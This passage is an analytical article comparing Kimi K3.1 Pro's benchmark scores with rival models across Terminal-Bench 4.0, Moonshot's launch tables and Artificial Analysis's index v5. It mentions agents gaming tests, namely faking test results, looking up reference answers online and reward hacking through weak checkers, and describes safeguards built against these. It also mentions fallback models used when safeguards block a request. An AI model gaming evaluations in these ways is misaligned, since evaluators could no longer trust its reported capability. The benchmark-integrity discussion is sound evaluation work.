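The pattern also holds when progress is measured in odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. Odds are a fairer measure than percentage points, which can mislead when models start from very different levels. Kimi's odds rose by a factor of about 14 on Terminal-Bench, 2.0 on AutomationBench-AA, 1.6 on GDP.pdf, 1.2 on HLE and 1.1 on both CritPt and SciCode. The AutomationBench-AA factor is approximate because the score includes partial credit.

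The explanation fits GDP.pdf and SciCode less well. GDP.pdf involves no tools, yet Kimi gained nine points on it. The strict marking may account for this, since meeting two or three more criteria in every hundred would be enough. SciCode is harder to explain. Programs mark its answers, which should make similar tasks ideal for reinforcement learning, but Kimi hardly improved. Perhaps a lack of scientific knowledge limits it, or K3 had already learned most of what this kind of training can teach about writing short programs. Moonshot's statement that the model "achieves consistent gains in every domain" is too strong for these results, because the gains on SciCode and CritPt are too small to distinguish from chance.

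The scores also do not show how much the additional reinforcement learning contributed, because Moonshot changed the data in an intermediate training stage as well. It has not published results for a version of K3 with only one of these changes.

Another possibility is that Moonshot's practice tasks closely resembled the tests. The tasks in Terminal-Bench and GDPval-AA are public, so a developer can build similar ones without copying any of them. A model trained on such similar tasks may improve more on the test than in ordinary use. Kimi's 15-point gain on AutomationBench-AA, which has a private test set, is therefore better evidence of a general improvement in agentic work than its much larger gain on Terminal-Bench.

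## Terminal-Bench 4.0, measured by Artificial Analysis and by Moonshot

Terminal-Bench 4.0 accounted for about half of Kimi K3.1 Pro's improvement over Kimi K3 on v4.3.2. It is also the only one of the nine tests in v5 on which Artificial Analysis lists Kimi as leading. Artificial Analysis measured Kimi's score at 67% and Moonshot measured it at 65.7%, but they disagree about whether Claude Opus 5.5 scores higher.

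### What the agent has to do

Stanford University researchers and the Laude Institute develop Terminal-Bench with outside contributors. Each task has written instructions and a container, an isolated environment with its own files and programs. The agent works in the container by typing terminal commands, which let it read files, install software, and write and run programs. A typical task takes minutes to hours, costs about $1 to $100 and needs up to 10,000 lines of code, according to Terminal-Bench (2026).

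Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reproduces part of a task from the first version of Terminal-Bench. The agent has to fit curves to peaks in some data and save each peak's position, width, height and offset in a fixed format. It might list the files, print the first few lines of data, then write a short Python script to fit the curves, compare them with the data and save the results. If the file used commas as decimal marks, the script might misread every value, and the agent would have to notice the error. A set of tests then checks the saved results. A person has already verified that a reference solution works.

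The current tasks are much harder and more varied. They cover software, machine learning, science, operations, security, hardware and media. The agent may have to produce a formal mathematical proof, a CAD file, a music score or a virtual machine image.

When the agent finishes, the testing software copies the agent's output into a second container and runs the tests there, so the agent can't alter the tests or leave behind a program that fakes their results. In Artificial Analysis's runs, a task fails if any test fails or the test program runs out of time.

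Agents have internet access, so they could look for a solution online. The Terminal-Bench team tells them not to, and calls this instruction "surprisingly effective". Before accepting a new task, the team also runs an agent that looks for ways to pass it without doing the work.

### How the test reached version 4.0

The first version of Terminal-Bench had some unreliable tasks. In one, the agent had to download a YouTube video, but YouTube kept changing its protections against bots, so a solution could work one day and fail the next (Merrill and Shaw, 2025). Version 2.0 has 89 tasks that were checked more carefully. Models initially scored below 65% on these (Merrill, Shaw, Carlini and colleagues, *Terminal-Bench*, 2026). Artificial Analysis has since measured 91.4% for Claude Fable 5.1 and 89.9% for GPT-6 Astra on version 2.1, a corrected edition.

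Version 3.0 made the test difficult again. It had 74 tasks, and the best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, passed 34.4%. It also separated models that had scored similarly. Claude Fable 5's lead over Claude Opus 4.8 grew from 4.9 percentage points on version 2.1 to 12.7 on version 3.0.

For version 4.0, the Terminal-Bench team removed eight tasks and fixed 19. Two of the eight had become too easy, two had public solutions, two provoked refusals, and two had quality or compatibility problems. The remaining 66 tasks each have an eight-hour time limit, which leading models rarely reach.

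The team also changed how much memory and processing power the agent gets. If a container has too little memory, the system may stop a program that would otherwise have worked, and the model fails for a reason unrelated to its ability. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) found that the computing set-up alone can change scores by more than the few percentage points that often separate leading models. Following Anthropic's method, the Terminal-Bench team first ran the tasks with far more resources than needed, then chose lower settings that left the results unchanged.

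Version 4.1 already exists, with the same 66 tasks but updated tests. The scores below are for 4.0 unless another version is named.

### Two sets of scores

Artificial Analysis' *Terminal-Bench 4.0 Benchmark* lists only the top three models: Kimi K3.1 Pro at 67.2%, Gemini 4 Carbon at 65.2% and GPT-6.2 Astra, a later version of GPT-6 Astra, at 64.1%. Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon rank lower, so neither can have scored more than 64.1%. The figures for GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 in the first column are from September.

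| Model | Artificial Analysis | Moonshot |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 67.2% | 65.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | at most 64.1% | 66.4% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | at most 64.1% | – |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 64% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 59.1% | 58.2% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 52.0% | 57.9% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 | – | 42.3% |
| GLM-5.3 | – | 41.8% |
| Kimi K3 | 13% | – |

In the second column, the scores for Kimi, Opus and Astra come from Moonshot AI's announcement. The others come from a longer version of Moonshot's table, which the Chinese technology journalist 问舟 (2026) reproduced in *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* when the weights came out.

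Artificial Analysis makes three attempts at each task, or 198 in total, so its percentages correspond to whole numbers of successes. Kimi succeeded 133 times and GPT-6 Astra 117 times. Sonnet 5.5's rounded score corresponds to 126 or 127 successes, six or seven fewer than Kimi.

### How the conditions differed

Artificial Analysis tests every model in the same deliberately simple harness, mini-SWE-agent. The harness gives the model one tool, for running shell commands, and never shortens or summarises the record of the model's earlier steps. Artificial Analysis adds a 500-step limit and otherwise keeps the time limits and computing resources set by the test's developers.

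Moonshot's comparison is less uniform. Franzen reports that the company combined its own tests with scores published elsewhere, and that the agent software differed. Every model in the table ran at max effort. The Claude and GPT models are also labeled "w/ fallback", which presumably means that another model takes over when safeguards block the first one. A fallback could raise scores on Terminal-Bench 4.0 because the test includes security tasks and refusals are one of its main remaining causes of error.

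Moonshot's scores for Opus and Astra differ from Artificial Analysis's, so Moonshot didn't take them from there. Kimi's 65.7% fits 130 successes in 198 attempts, or three attempts per task. None of the five rivals' scores can result from three complete runs, but four fit five runs. Opus's 66.4%, for example, fits 219 successes in 330 attempts. The Terminal-Bench team's own example command also uses five attempts per task. Moonshot therefore probably took most of the rival scores from other people's runs, or at least tested those models separately from Kimi. This evidence isn't conclusive, because about a third of all percentages with one decimal place would fit five runs by chance.

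The harness matters more than the number of attempts. On the Terminal-Bench 2.1 leaderboard, GPT-5.5 scored 83.4% in OpenAI's Codex and 78.2% in Terminus 2, the Terminal-Bench team's harness. Fable 5 scored 83.1% in Anthropic's Claude Code and 80.4% in Terminus 2. Using the model developer's own harness thus added about three to five points, several times the 0.7-point gap between Kimi and Opus in Moonshot's table.

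Moonshot tested Kimi K3 on version 2.1 in its own harness, Kimi Code. If it used Kimi Code again for K3.1 Pro, there was no visible benefit, since the model did slightly better in Artificial Analysis's plain harness, though by only three successes out of 198. Fable 5.1's two scores are almost six points apart, which is harder to put down to chance. Fable may work better in Claude Code, if the higher score came from there.

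### Which differences are large enough to matter

Each of the 66 tasks is worth 1.5 percentage points. In Moonshot's table, Opus therefore leads Kimi by about half a task, and Kimi leads Astra by about five tasks. Kimi's score has a standard error of up to 5.8 points, or about 5.0 if repeated runs reduce it as much as assumed earlier for the index.

However, both sets of results use the same 66 tasks. On the same assumption, if the test were repeated on just those tasks with three runs per model, the gap between two models would have a standard error of about three points.

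Kimi's lead over GPT-6 Astra easily passes this check. The lead is 8.1 points in Artificial Analysis's results and 7.5 in Moonshot's, so it also holds under two different sets of conditions. Kimi is very probably better than Astra at these 66 tasks. It is less certain that Kimi is better at terminal work in general, because Astra might do better on a different set of tasks. Two equally good models would show a gap of eight points about one time in ten, and Moonshot's results don't reduce that doubt because they come from the same tasks.

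Kimi and Opus 5.5 are too close to rank. Moonshot's results put Opus 0.7 points ahead, while Artificial Analysis's put Kimi at least 3.1 points ahead. Even the lead in Artificial Analysis's results could be as small as one standard error for repeated runs. The same is true of Kimi's lead over Sonnet 5.5 and possibly its lead over Argon, though Argon's exact score could be well below its upper limit. Kimi's first place in Artificial Analysis's results is good evidence that it is among the best models on this test, but not that it is the best.

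Kimi K3.1 Pro's lead over other open-weight models is much clearer. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 and GLM-5.3 are more than 23 points, or about 15 tasks, behind it in Moonshot's table. Different harnesses could account for some of that gap, but probably not most of it.

Using the 65.7% measurement instead of the 67.2% one would lower Kimi's Intelligence Index total by only 0.15 points.

### Why did Kimi K3 score only 13%?

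Kimi K3's low score has no documented explanation. It is surprising because K3 did well on version 2.1, where Moonshot reported 88.3% in Kimi Code, according to the research firm SemiAnalysis.

Time-outs are an unlikely cause. In July, Artificial Analysis found that K3 took nearly an hour per task on AA-Briefcase, which is slow but far below Terminal-Bench's eight-hour limit. The 500-step limit or a limit on output length could have stopped some attempts. In the Terminal-Bench team's runs, Claude Sonnet 5 used more than three times as many tokens as Claude Opus 5 and sometimes exceeded its output limit.

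The harness doesn't seem to be the main problem either. On DeepSWE, another coding test, K3 scored 67.5% in Kimi Code and 67.3% in mini-SWE-agent. K3 also did badly on a related test, Terminal-Bench-Science, in a different harness. It passed 7.1% of the tasks in Claude Code, compared with 30.0% for Claude Opus 5.

A real weakness on long, difficult tasks is more likely, and it could easily have gone unnoticed on version 2.1. Claude Sonnet 5 fell from 74.6% on version 2.1 to 14.6% on version 3.0, and GPT-5.6 Luna from 75.7% to 14.3%. As on GDP.pdf, small differences in reliability add up. If a task had 20 critical steps and a mistake at any of them ruined the result, a model that got each step right 90% of the time would pass 12% of the time. At 98% per step, it would pass 67% of the time. Those pass rates are almost exactly the scores of Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro, although real tasks are less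 tidy and agents can often correct their mistakes.

Data from real users' sessions also suggest that K3 had trouble with shell commands. Agent Arena, which ranks models using such data, rated K3 4.5% below average for reliability at running shell commands and K3.1 Pro 7.9% above average, 问舟 reports.

GLM-5.3's scores don't fit this explanation well. It did only slightly better than K3 on Terminal-Bench-Science, at 8.1%, but Moonshot's table lists it at 41.8% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, three times K3's score. The two scores on 4.0 come from different evaluators, so the comparison is imperfect. Still, some technical problem may have lowered K3's score further. If so, part of the 54-point rise from K3 to K3.1 Pro would come from that problem disappearing rather than from better training.

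## Moonshot's own comparison with Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra

Moonshot AI's launch comparison includes 14 coding, science and knowledge-work tests, one of which is Terminal-Bench 4.0. Franzen reported six of the results for Kimi K3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. A Chinese commentary, 字母榜's *K3.1 Pro让了一只手，仍吊打GPT-6 Astra* (2026), adds the scores for BenchCAD without tools.

| Test | Type of work | Kimi K3.1 Pro | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5.5 |
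|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Marathon | Long coding projects | 51.7 | 42.5 | 46.3 |
| Agents' Last Exam | Difficult agentic tasks | 43.2 | 41.8 | 42.6 |
| OfficeQA Pro v2 | Analysis of financial documents | 64.4 | 54.4 | 62.2 |
| BenchCAD, with tools | Rebuilding 3D objects | 92.7 | 95.9 | 96.2 |
| BenchCAD, without tools | Rebuilding 3D objects | 72.8 | – | 73.0 |
| Terminal-Bench-Science | Scientific research | 38.1 | 68.1 | 63.3 |
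| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Terminal work | 65.7 | 58.2 | 66.4 |

Willison read Moonshot's results as putting Kimi roughly level with both rivals. That is fair for most of these rows, but on Terminal-Bench-Science Kimi is 25 points behind Opus and 30 behind Astra.

Kimi also scored 58.6 on Frontier Finance, which covers investment work from screening companies to analysing their earnings. That put it second, according to 新智元's *刚刚，Kimi K3.1 Pro杀进全球前四，Agent第一！*.

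### What the tests involve

Kimi's largest lead over Opus is on SWE-Marathon, but Moonshot's models were already strong there. Moonshot's July model card for Kimi K3 listed a score of 42.0, ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 at 40.0, GPT-5.6 Sol at 39.0 and Claude Fable 5 at 35.0. K3's score is almost the same as Astra's 42.5 in the October table, although K3 was nine points behind Astra on v4.3.2 of the Intelligence Index. Either Moonshot's models are better at long coding projects than at most other work, or something about the test or the way Moonshot runs it favors them.

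OfficeQA Pro v2 uses real financial documents, many of them scans. The model has to find the relevant files, check whether their figures agree and calculate an answer in several steps. A hypothetical question might ask how much a company's interest costs rose between two years, when a later report has corrected the first year's figure. A model that stops at the first matching table would get it wrong.

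In BenchCAD, the model sees an object from several angles and writes code that rebuilds it in a computer-aided design (CAD) program. Kimi and Opus are practically tied without tools. With tools, Kimi gains 20 points and Opus 23, presumably because a model can then run its code, look at the object and correct mistakes.

A trial by 新智元 gives an idea of how this works, although it used the 3D program Blender and was not part of BenchCAD. Given a hand-drawn sketch of a tilt-rotor aircraft, K3.1 Pro wrote a 608-line script that blocked export of the model if the rotor diameter was off by a millimetre. It then compared the rendered aircraft with the sketch and made corrections. The job took about 40 minutes.

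With tools, all three models score close to the maximum on BenchCAD. Kimi falls 7.3 points short of a perfect score, nearly twice Opus's shortfall of 3.8 points.

### Which leads are large enough to mean something

That depends on how many tasks each test has. Suppose that the results of two models on the same tasks have a correlation of 0.5, as assumed earlier for the index. If p is the average of their scores and n the number of tasks, the standard error of the gap is √(p(1 − p) / n). The gap reaches 1.96 standard errors, the usual threshold for statistical significance, when

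n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / gap²

The next table gives Kimi's lead in points and the number of tasks needed to reach that threshold. A minus sign means Kimi is behind.

| Test | Lead over Opus 5.5 | Tasks needed | Lead over Astra | Tasks needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Marathon | +5.4 | 330 | +9.2 | 110 |
| Agents' Last Exam | +0.6 | 26,000 | +1.4 | 4,800 |
| OfficeQA Pro v2 | +2.2 | 1,800 | +10.0 | 93 |
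| BenchCAD, with tools | −3.5 | 160 | −3.2 | 200 |
| Terminal-Bench-Science | −25.2 | 15 | −30.0 | 11 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | −0.7 | 18,000 | +7.5 | 160 |

These numbers treat every task as pass or fail. A test that gives partial credit would usually need fewer tasks.

Terminal-Bench-Science has 70 tasks, enough that chance can't explain Kimi's losses there. Kimi's first place on Agents' Last Exam is best read as a three-way tie, because the test would need thousands of tasks to separate the three models. Agentic tests are rarely that large. The largest in v4.3.2 of the index, AutomationBench-AA, has 657 tasks.

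The three OfficeQA scores are consistent with a 90-question test on which Kimi answered 58 correctly, Opus 56 and Astra 49. If that is right, Kimi's two-question lead over Opus means very little, and its nine-question lead over Astra is just short of the threshold.

SWE-Marathon is probably small too. Moonshot's July table contains six scores for it, and a results table for the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on AlphaNeural's website contains five more. Both tables print one decimal place, yet all 11 scores are whole numbers, as expected with 100 attempts per model, such as five at each of 20 tasks or one at each of 100. The October scores also fit 20 tasks, with three attempts per task for Kimi and four for each rival, though they fit 100 tasks as well.

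Kimi's lead over Opus would be about one standard error with 100 tasks and about half of one with 20. Its lead over Astra is stronger evidence but still falls short of the threshold with either number of tasks.

The two tables also differ on Claude Opus 4.8's SWE-Marathon score. Moonshot lists its rival's model at 40.0, higher than the 26.0 that AlphaNeural's copy appears to show, judging by which columns match on other tests. A different harness or effort setting could explain the difference, as could a revision of the test. The 14-point difference is well over twice Kimi's lead over Opus 5.5.

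### Where the scores came from

Andreas Maier's *Kimi K3.1 Pro: Near the Frontier, With Its Hacking Skills Deliberately Trimmed* (2026), a newsletter post, summarises the footnotes to Moonshot's results. Moonshot ran Kimi mostly in Claude Code, Anthropic's harness. For rival scores it didn't measure itself, Moonshot used public leaderboards and the developers' blogs and system cards (documents that describe a model and its safety tests).

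Moonshot had also used mixed sources in its comparisons for Kimi K3. According to the K3 model card, it took GLM-5.2's score on the coding test DeepSWE from published GLM results. A third party tested Claude Fable 5 for a comparison on optimising code for graphics chips, according to Moonshot's K3 launch post.

This arrangement can help the model being launched. A developer that runs its own model can notice that a time limit is too short or that a tool returns its output in an awkward format, fix the problem and run the test again. It can't do this for a score copied from a leaderboard, though rivals have usually taken the same care with the scores on their own blogs. Moonshot also gave up one possible advantage by running most tests in Claude Code, a harness Anthropic designed for Claude models. However, Moonshot may have trained Kimi to work in Claude Code because many programmers use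 it.

According to one of the two footnotes on scoring, Moonshot gave zero to competitors' OfficeQA runs that looked up the reference answers online. This is reasonable, because finding a published answer is not financial analysis. But Maier points out that Moonshot applied the rule itself and its own model stood to benefit. If the test does have 90 questions, disqualifying three otherwise correct answers from Opus would move it from first to second. The comparison would be easier to trust if Moonshot published the number of disqualified runs for every model, including Kimi.

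The other footnote is about ProgramBench, a coding test for which Moonshot reported the share of tasks above a pass mark it chose, instead of the raw score. A pass mark can change the order of the models. Suppose model A passes 94% of the checks on every task, while model B passes all the checks on half of the tasks and 80% on the rest. A has the higher average, 94% to 90%. B leads 50% to zero with a pass mark of 95%, but A leads 100% to 50% with a pass mark of 90%.

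A pass mark can make sense because a program that fails a few checks may be useless in practice. It may also separate models with similar averages. In July, the top five models in Moonshot's table all scored between 70.8 and 77.8 on ProgramBench. But a pass mark is most convincing when the test's creators set it before anyone has seen the results.

### The choice of tests and rivals

The longer Moonshot table that 问舟 reproduced compares Kimi K3.1 Pro with five rivals but omits Gemini 4 Argon, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Muse Wonder Full. Sonnet and Muse Wonder are two of the three models that scored higher than Kimi on v4.3.2.

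Sonnet would have been an especially strong rival in financial work. It scored 50.6% on DAYJOB, Surge AI's tax test, which is the best result and about three times Kimi's. Opus is also far ahead of Kimi on DAYJOB, but Moonshot's table puts Kimi two points ahead of Opus on OfficeQA, which also requires careful reading of financial documents, so which of the two looks better at finance depends on the test.

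In the six rows with scores for all three models, Opus has the highest average, 62.8, followed by Astra at 60.2 and Kimi at 59.3. Removing one test, Terminal-Bench-Science, moves Kimi from last place to first, with 63.5 to Opus's 62.7 and Astra's 58.6. Neither set of averages is a good measure of overall ability, because both give equal weight to tests that have little in common.

Selective reporting can make one model appear to lead another when there is no real difference between them. Suppose a developer runs 28 tests on which its model and a rival are equally good, and the measured gap on each test has a standard error of five points. If the developer publishes only the 14 most favourable results, its model will appear to lead by about four points on average.

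Moonshot clearly didn't select its tests this way. It would have left out Terminal-Bench-Science first, and probably BenchCAD with tools next. In July, it even published a loss on its own private coding test, where Fable 5 beat K3 by 76.9 to 72.9. These losses make the rest of the table more believable, as does Artificial Analysis's similar result on Terminal-Bench 4.0. But Moonshot may still have favoured tests in the areas where it has worked hardest, while including some bad results. The three areas its announcement promotes are coding, 3D design and finance.

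### Moonshot's private tests

Several of the improvements Moonshot reports come from tests that outsiders can't run. The main coding test among them is Kimi Code Bench 3.0 Long-horizon, which covers engineering projects with many steps. K3.1 Pro scored 61.2% on it, compared with 55.95% for K3.

A private test reduces the risk of leaked tasks and lets a developer run its old and new models under the same conditions. But Moonshot may have used the test during development to choose between training methods. If it did, the final model's score will tend to be a little too high, because the company kept the methods that happened to do well on those tasks. The test would also need around 340 pass-or-fail tasks for the gain of about five points to reach the threshold used above.

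Moonshot compares K3.1 Pro's score on version 3.0 of the benchmark only with K3's. The July table gave five rivals' scores on version 2.0, so other companies' models can clearly be tested on the benchmark. Without rivals' scores on version 3.0, the 61.2% score can't be used to compare Kimi with Opus or Astra.

In Artificial Analysis's runs of Terminal-Bench 4.0, K3 scored 13% and K3.1 Pro scored 54 points higher, which made its odds of success about 14 times K3's. Its odds were only 1.24 times K3's on Kimi Code Bench and about 1.5 times on SWE-Marathon. If K3 had been bad at long coding tasks in general, K3.1 Pro should have improved much more on these two tests. K3's low score on Terminal-Bench 4.0 was probably due to a narrower weakness or a technical problem, so most of the 54-point rise shouldn't be read as an improvement in Kimi's programming.

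Moonshot also has three private finance tests. According to *月之暗面发布Kimi K3.1 Pro* (邹瑾, 2026), K3.1 Pro improved on K3 by 14% in financial modelling and 20% in financial research, and by a factor of about 4.2 in business operations. The last figure doesn't show how many tasks K3.1 Pro completes, because a 4.2-fold improvement could be a rise from 20% to 84%, or from 5% to 21%, which would mean it still fails most of them.

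To test factual accuracy, Moonshot wrote questions intended to provoke mistakes and measured the share of individual claims in the answers that were false. That share fell from 23.4% for K3 to 8.3% for K3.1 Pro. Moonshot warns that these are not everyday error rates, as Maier notes. A model can also lower its error rate on this measure by surrounding a doubtful claim with several safe ones. The large drop is still encouraging, because K3 often guessed when it didn't know the answer.

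### Moonshot's explanation for the gains

Moonshot attributes the improvement to the extra reinforcement learning, which trained the model on all the domains together, including coding, finance and 3D design. What the model learns in one domain, such as checking a result before submitting it, may help in another.

Training on such different tasks is hard to organise because an attempt at a short question may take a minute, while a coding project may take hours. Expensive processors can sit idle until the slowest attempts finish. Besides the sandboxes, Moonshot says it improved how it schedules attempts, the training software and how the model handles very long inputs.

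The shared platform that checks the quality of practice tasks matters more as the computing budget grows. Suppose a coding task's checker accepts any program that prints the expected answer, even if the program calculates nothing. Reinforcement learning will reward that shortcut, and more training will make the model better at finding it.

Moonshot says these changes mean that each increase in computing power brings "stable, predictable returns". To support this, Moonshot would need scores from several stages of training and the amount of computing power used up to each stage. Maier points out that Moonshot didn't state in the announcement how much computing power it used.

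Moonshot illustrates the behaviour it wanted with an internal trial in which K3.1 Pro built a walking simulator on an open-source model of the human body with 402 muscle components. At first, the simulated person fell within seconds. After 167 assignments and 420 reviews, it could walk for 11.2 seconds, but changing the reward didn't improve its arm movements. K3.1 Pro then tested how the body moved without the controller correcting it, and found and fixed 36 errors in the calculation of the shoulder muscles' leverage.

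字母榜 credits Moonshot and its quality platform with finding the fault, but Moonshot credits the model in its announcement. The case is a good example of an agent checking its tools for faults instead of continuing to adjust its settings, though it is a single trial that Moonshot picked, with no equivalent from Opus or Astra.

问舟 reports that Moonshot also replaced some of K3's full attention layers with gated sparse ones. In a full attention layer, the model compares each token with all the tokens before it, which takes a lot of computation in long documents or agent sessions. A sparse layer makes only some of those comparisons. The change was mainly meant to reduce the computation needed for long inputs, so it probably helped the scores indirectly, by letting Moonshot run more or longer practice attempts on the same hardware.

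## The new index version that lowered the score to 46

On October 27, 2026, four days after Kimi K3.1 Pro's launch, Artificial Analysis replaced v4.3.2 of the Intelligence Index with v5. Kimi lost nine points, while Claude Opus 5.5 kept its score and GPT-6 Astra gained four.

| Model | v4.3.2 | v5 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 58 | 58 | 0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53 | 57 | +4 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 53 | 50 | −3 |
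| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 55 | 46 | −9 |

Kimi also lost its fourth place. When Artificial Analysis launched v5, models from Anthropic and OpenAI held the top five places and Gemini 4 Argon was sixth, so Kimi was seventh at best. Some reports mix up the two versions. EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) gives Kimi a score of "about 46 to 47" and says it "at times ranked fourth overall", but Kimi ranked fourth on v4.3.2, where it scored 55.

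Other open-weight models also fell. GLM-5.3 dropped from 44 on v4.3 to 32 on v5, tying with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 for the best v5 score among models that people could already download. Claude Haiku 5.5, from Anthropic's cheapest line, scored higher, at 36.

### What changed in the index

| Test | Weight in v4.3.2 | Weight in v5 | Private tasks or answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AA-Briefcase v1.1 | 15% | 15% | Yes |
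| AutomationBench-AA | 5% | 5% | Yes |
| GDP.pdf | 10% | 5% | No |
| GDPval-AA v2.1 | 10% | – | No |
| AA-LCR v1.1 | 5% | – | No |
| SciCode | 10% | – | No |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | – | 15% | Yes |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 10% | 10% | No |
| Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 | – | 15% | No |
| CritPt (v2 hard subset in v5) | 10% | 10% | Yes |
| Humanity's Last Exam (HLE-Diamond in v5) | 10% | 10% | No |
| AA-Omniscience (v1.1 in v5) | 15% | 15% | Yes |

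Two new tests, FrontierCode 2.0 and Terminal-Bench-Science, make up more than 30% of the index's weight. To make room for them, Artificial Analysis removed three tests and halved the weight of GDP.pdf. The private share of the index rose from 45% to 60%, entirely because of FrontierCode 2.0.

#### FrontierCode 2.0

This test comes from Cognition, a company that makes AI coding agents. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) argues that models have shown they can write correct code, but that it is still unclear whether they can write good code. The test therefore measures whether a maintainer, one of the people who run an open-source project, would merge the agent's change.

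Suppose a software library misreads dates in leap years. An agent might fix the bug but also reformat 20 unrelated files, making the change hard to review. The change would pass an ordinary coding test, but a maintainer would probably send it back. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, the maintainers' rubrics for the previous version covered whether a change works, whether it breaks anything else, whether it builds cleanly and whether it follows the project's conventions.

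Artificial Analysis allows the agent up to 500 turns per attempt. An attempt scores zero if it fails any blocking criterion or if the agent looked up the solution. Other attempts earn a weighted share of the rubric's points. GPT-6 Luna, an OpenAI model, applies the rubric, so no maintainer reads the individual changes.

FrontierCode 2.0 is much harder than version 1.1. Kimi K3 scored 43.6% on 1.1, while the stronger K3.1 Pro scored 25.5% on 2.0.

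#### Terminal-Bench-Science

The 70 tasks in Terminal-Bench-Science are research workflows that scientists wrote and reviewed. Nineteen come from the life sciences, 17 each from the physical and mathematical sciences, nine from engineering and eight from the earth sciences. As in Terminal-Bench 4.0, the agent types commands in an isolated environment and has to pass every check.

As an invented example, an agent might be asked to locate an earthquake from the raw recordings of a dozen stations. It would have to find when the waves arrived at each station, notice that one station's clock was wrong, choose a model of how fast the waves travel and save the coordinates. The coordinates would pass the checks only if they fell within a narrow margin. Such tasks require scientific judgement at several points, and a plausible but wrong choice early on may produce no error message.

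In Artificial Analysis's runs, the agent can take up to 1,000 steps, but each command can run for at most 30 seconds. To run a longer simulation, the agent has to start it in the background and check on it later.

#### HLE-Diamond and the CritPt hard subset

HLE-Diamond is a cleaned and updated selection of questions from Humanity's Last Exam, made by the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, which also created the original exam. Of its 1,000 questions, 272 include images, whereas Artificial Analysis's version of the old exam had only text. Leading models find the knowledge half harder than the reasoning half. Opus 5.5 and Astra both scored 78% on reasoning, but 58% and 50%, respectively, on knowledge.

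The physicists behind CritPt revised its 70 problems for v2, which also lets models run Python code while they work. Artificial Analysis counts only 40 of the problems in v5, having removed the 30 that seven leading models had solved in all five attempts. Scores still went up, because running code raised them more than removing the 30 problems lowered them. Kimi K3.1 Pro rose from 25% on the old test to 45% on the new one, and Opus from 32% to 61%.

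### Where the 12 points come from

The next table shows how many points Kimi trails Opus 5.5 and Astra by on each test, multiplied by the test's weight. A negative number means Kimi is ahead. The numbers for AutomationBench-AA, GDP.pdf and Terminal-Bench 4.0, which stayed in the index, are based on the results given earlier.

| Test | Weight | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Opus 5.5 | Astra | Opus's lead (index points) | Astra's lead (index points) |
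|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench-Science | 15% | 34% | 59% | 63% | 3.75 | 4.35 |
| HLE-Diamond | 10% | 37% | 68% | 64% | 3.10 | 2.70 |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | 15% | 25.5% | 46% | 42% | 3.08 | 2.48 |
| CritPt v2 hard subset | 10% | 45% | 61% | at most 72% | 1.60 | at most 2.70 |
| AutomationBench-AA | 5% | 73% | 70% | 68.5% | −0.15 | −0.23 |
| GDP.pdf | 5% | 31% | 26% | 33.2% | −0.25 | 0.11 |
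| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 10% | 67.2% | at most 64.1% | 59.1% | −0.31 or lower | −0.81 |
| AA-Briefcase and AA-Omniscience | 30% | – | – | – | about 1.2 | about −0.3 |
| Total | 100% | 46 | 58 | 57 | 12 | 11 |

Kimi's FrontierCode score comes from the Chinese news report *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线* (杨, 2026). The score is consistent with the launch article, in which Artificial Analysis names DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 as the best open-weight model on the test, with 28%.

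The first four rows add up to 11.5 points, almost the whole gap to Opus. The figure for AA-Briefcase and AA-Omniscience is the total minus the other rows. Rounding of the totals alone could move this figure by a point in either direction, so Opus is probably ahead on these two tests combined, but perhaps only slightly.

Astra scored 72% on CritPt at high effort, but its index score of 57 is for max effort. Its CritPt score at max effort can't be higher than 72%, because Artificial Analysis would have reported a higher score as its best. If it was 65%, Astra's lead from CritPt would shrink to 2.0 points, and the part of its overall lead left for AA-Briefcase and AA-Omniscience would become slightly positive. Either way, Kimi and Astra are about level on those two tests, and Astra's overall lead comes from science, expert questions and mergeable code.

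These gaps are far too large to be due to chance, unlike the gaps of two or three points on v4.3.2. The standard error of a gap, calculated the same way, rises from 1.4 points on v4.3.2 to about 1.7 on v5 because v5 relies more on small tests. Kimi trails Opus by about seven times that. Opus's one-point lead over Astra is smaller than the standard error and could easily be due to chance.

### Why the gap grew from three points to 12

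Comparing the gap on each old test with the gap on its replacement shows how much each change added to Opus's lead.

| Change in v5 | Effect on Opus's lead over Kimi (index points) |
|---|---|
| Adding Terminal-Bench-Science | +3.75 |
| Adding FrontierCode 2.0 | +3.1 |
| Replacing HLE with HLE-Diamond | +2.2 |
| Replacing CritPt with the v2 hard subset | +0.9 |
| Halving the weight of GDP.pdf | +0.25 |
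| Removing GDPval-AA | −0.1 |

These changes add up to about ten points, but the published gap grew by nine. Rounding could explain the difference. Opus may also have lost about a point of its lead when SciCode and AA-LCR were removed from the index, since it was probably ahead of Kimi on at least one of them.

#### Tuning to public tests

One explanation is that developers had tuned their models to public tests and that private tests exposed this. In September, Artificial Analysis gave more weight to private test sets "to prevent gaming". 杨 argues that v5 replaced most of the public questions with private ones, which removed the part of the scores that came from optimising for public tests.

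This overstates the change, since 45% of the weight was already private. If tuning had inflated Kimi's results on public tests, Kimi should also be closer to Opus on those than on private ones. Instead, it trails Opus by an average of about 16 percentage points on public tests and ten on private ones. The public tests have 40% of the weight in v5 and account for about 6.3 points of the gap, while the private tests have 60% and account for about 5.7.

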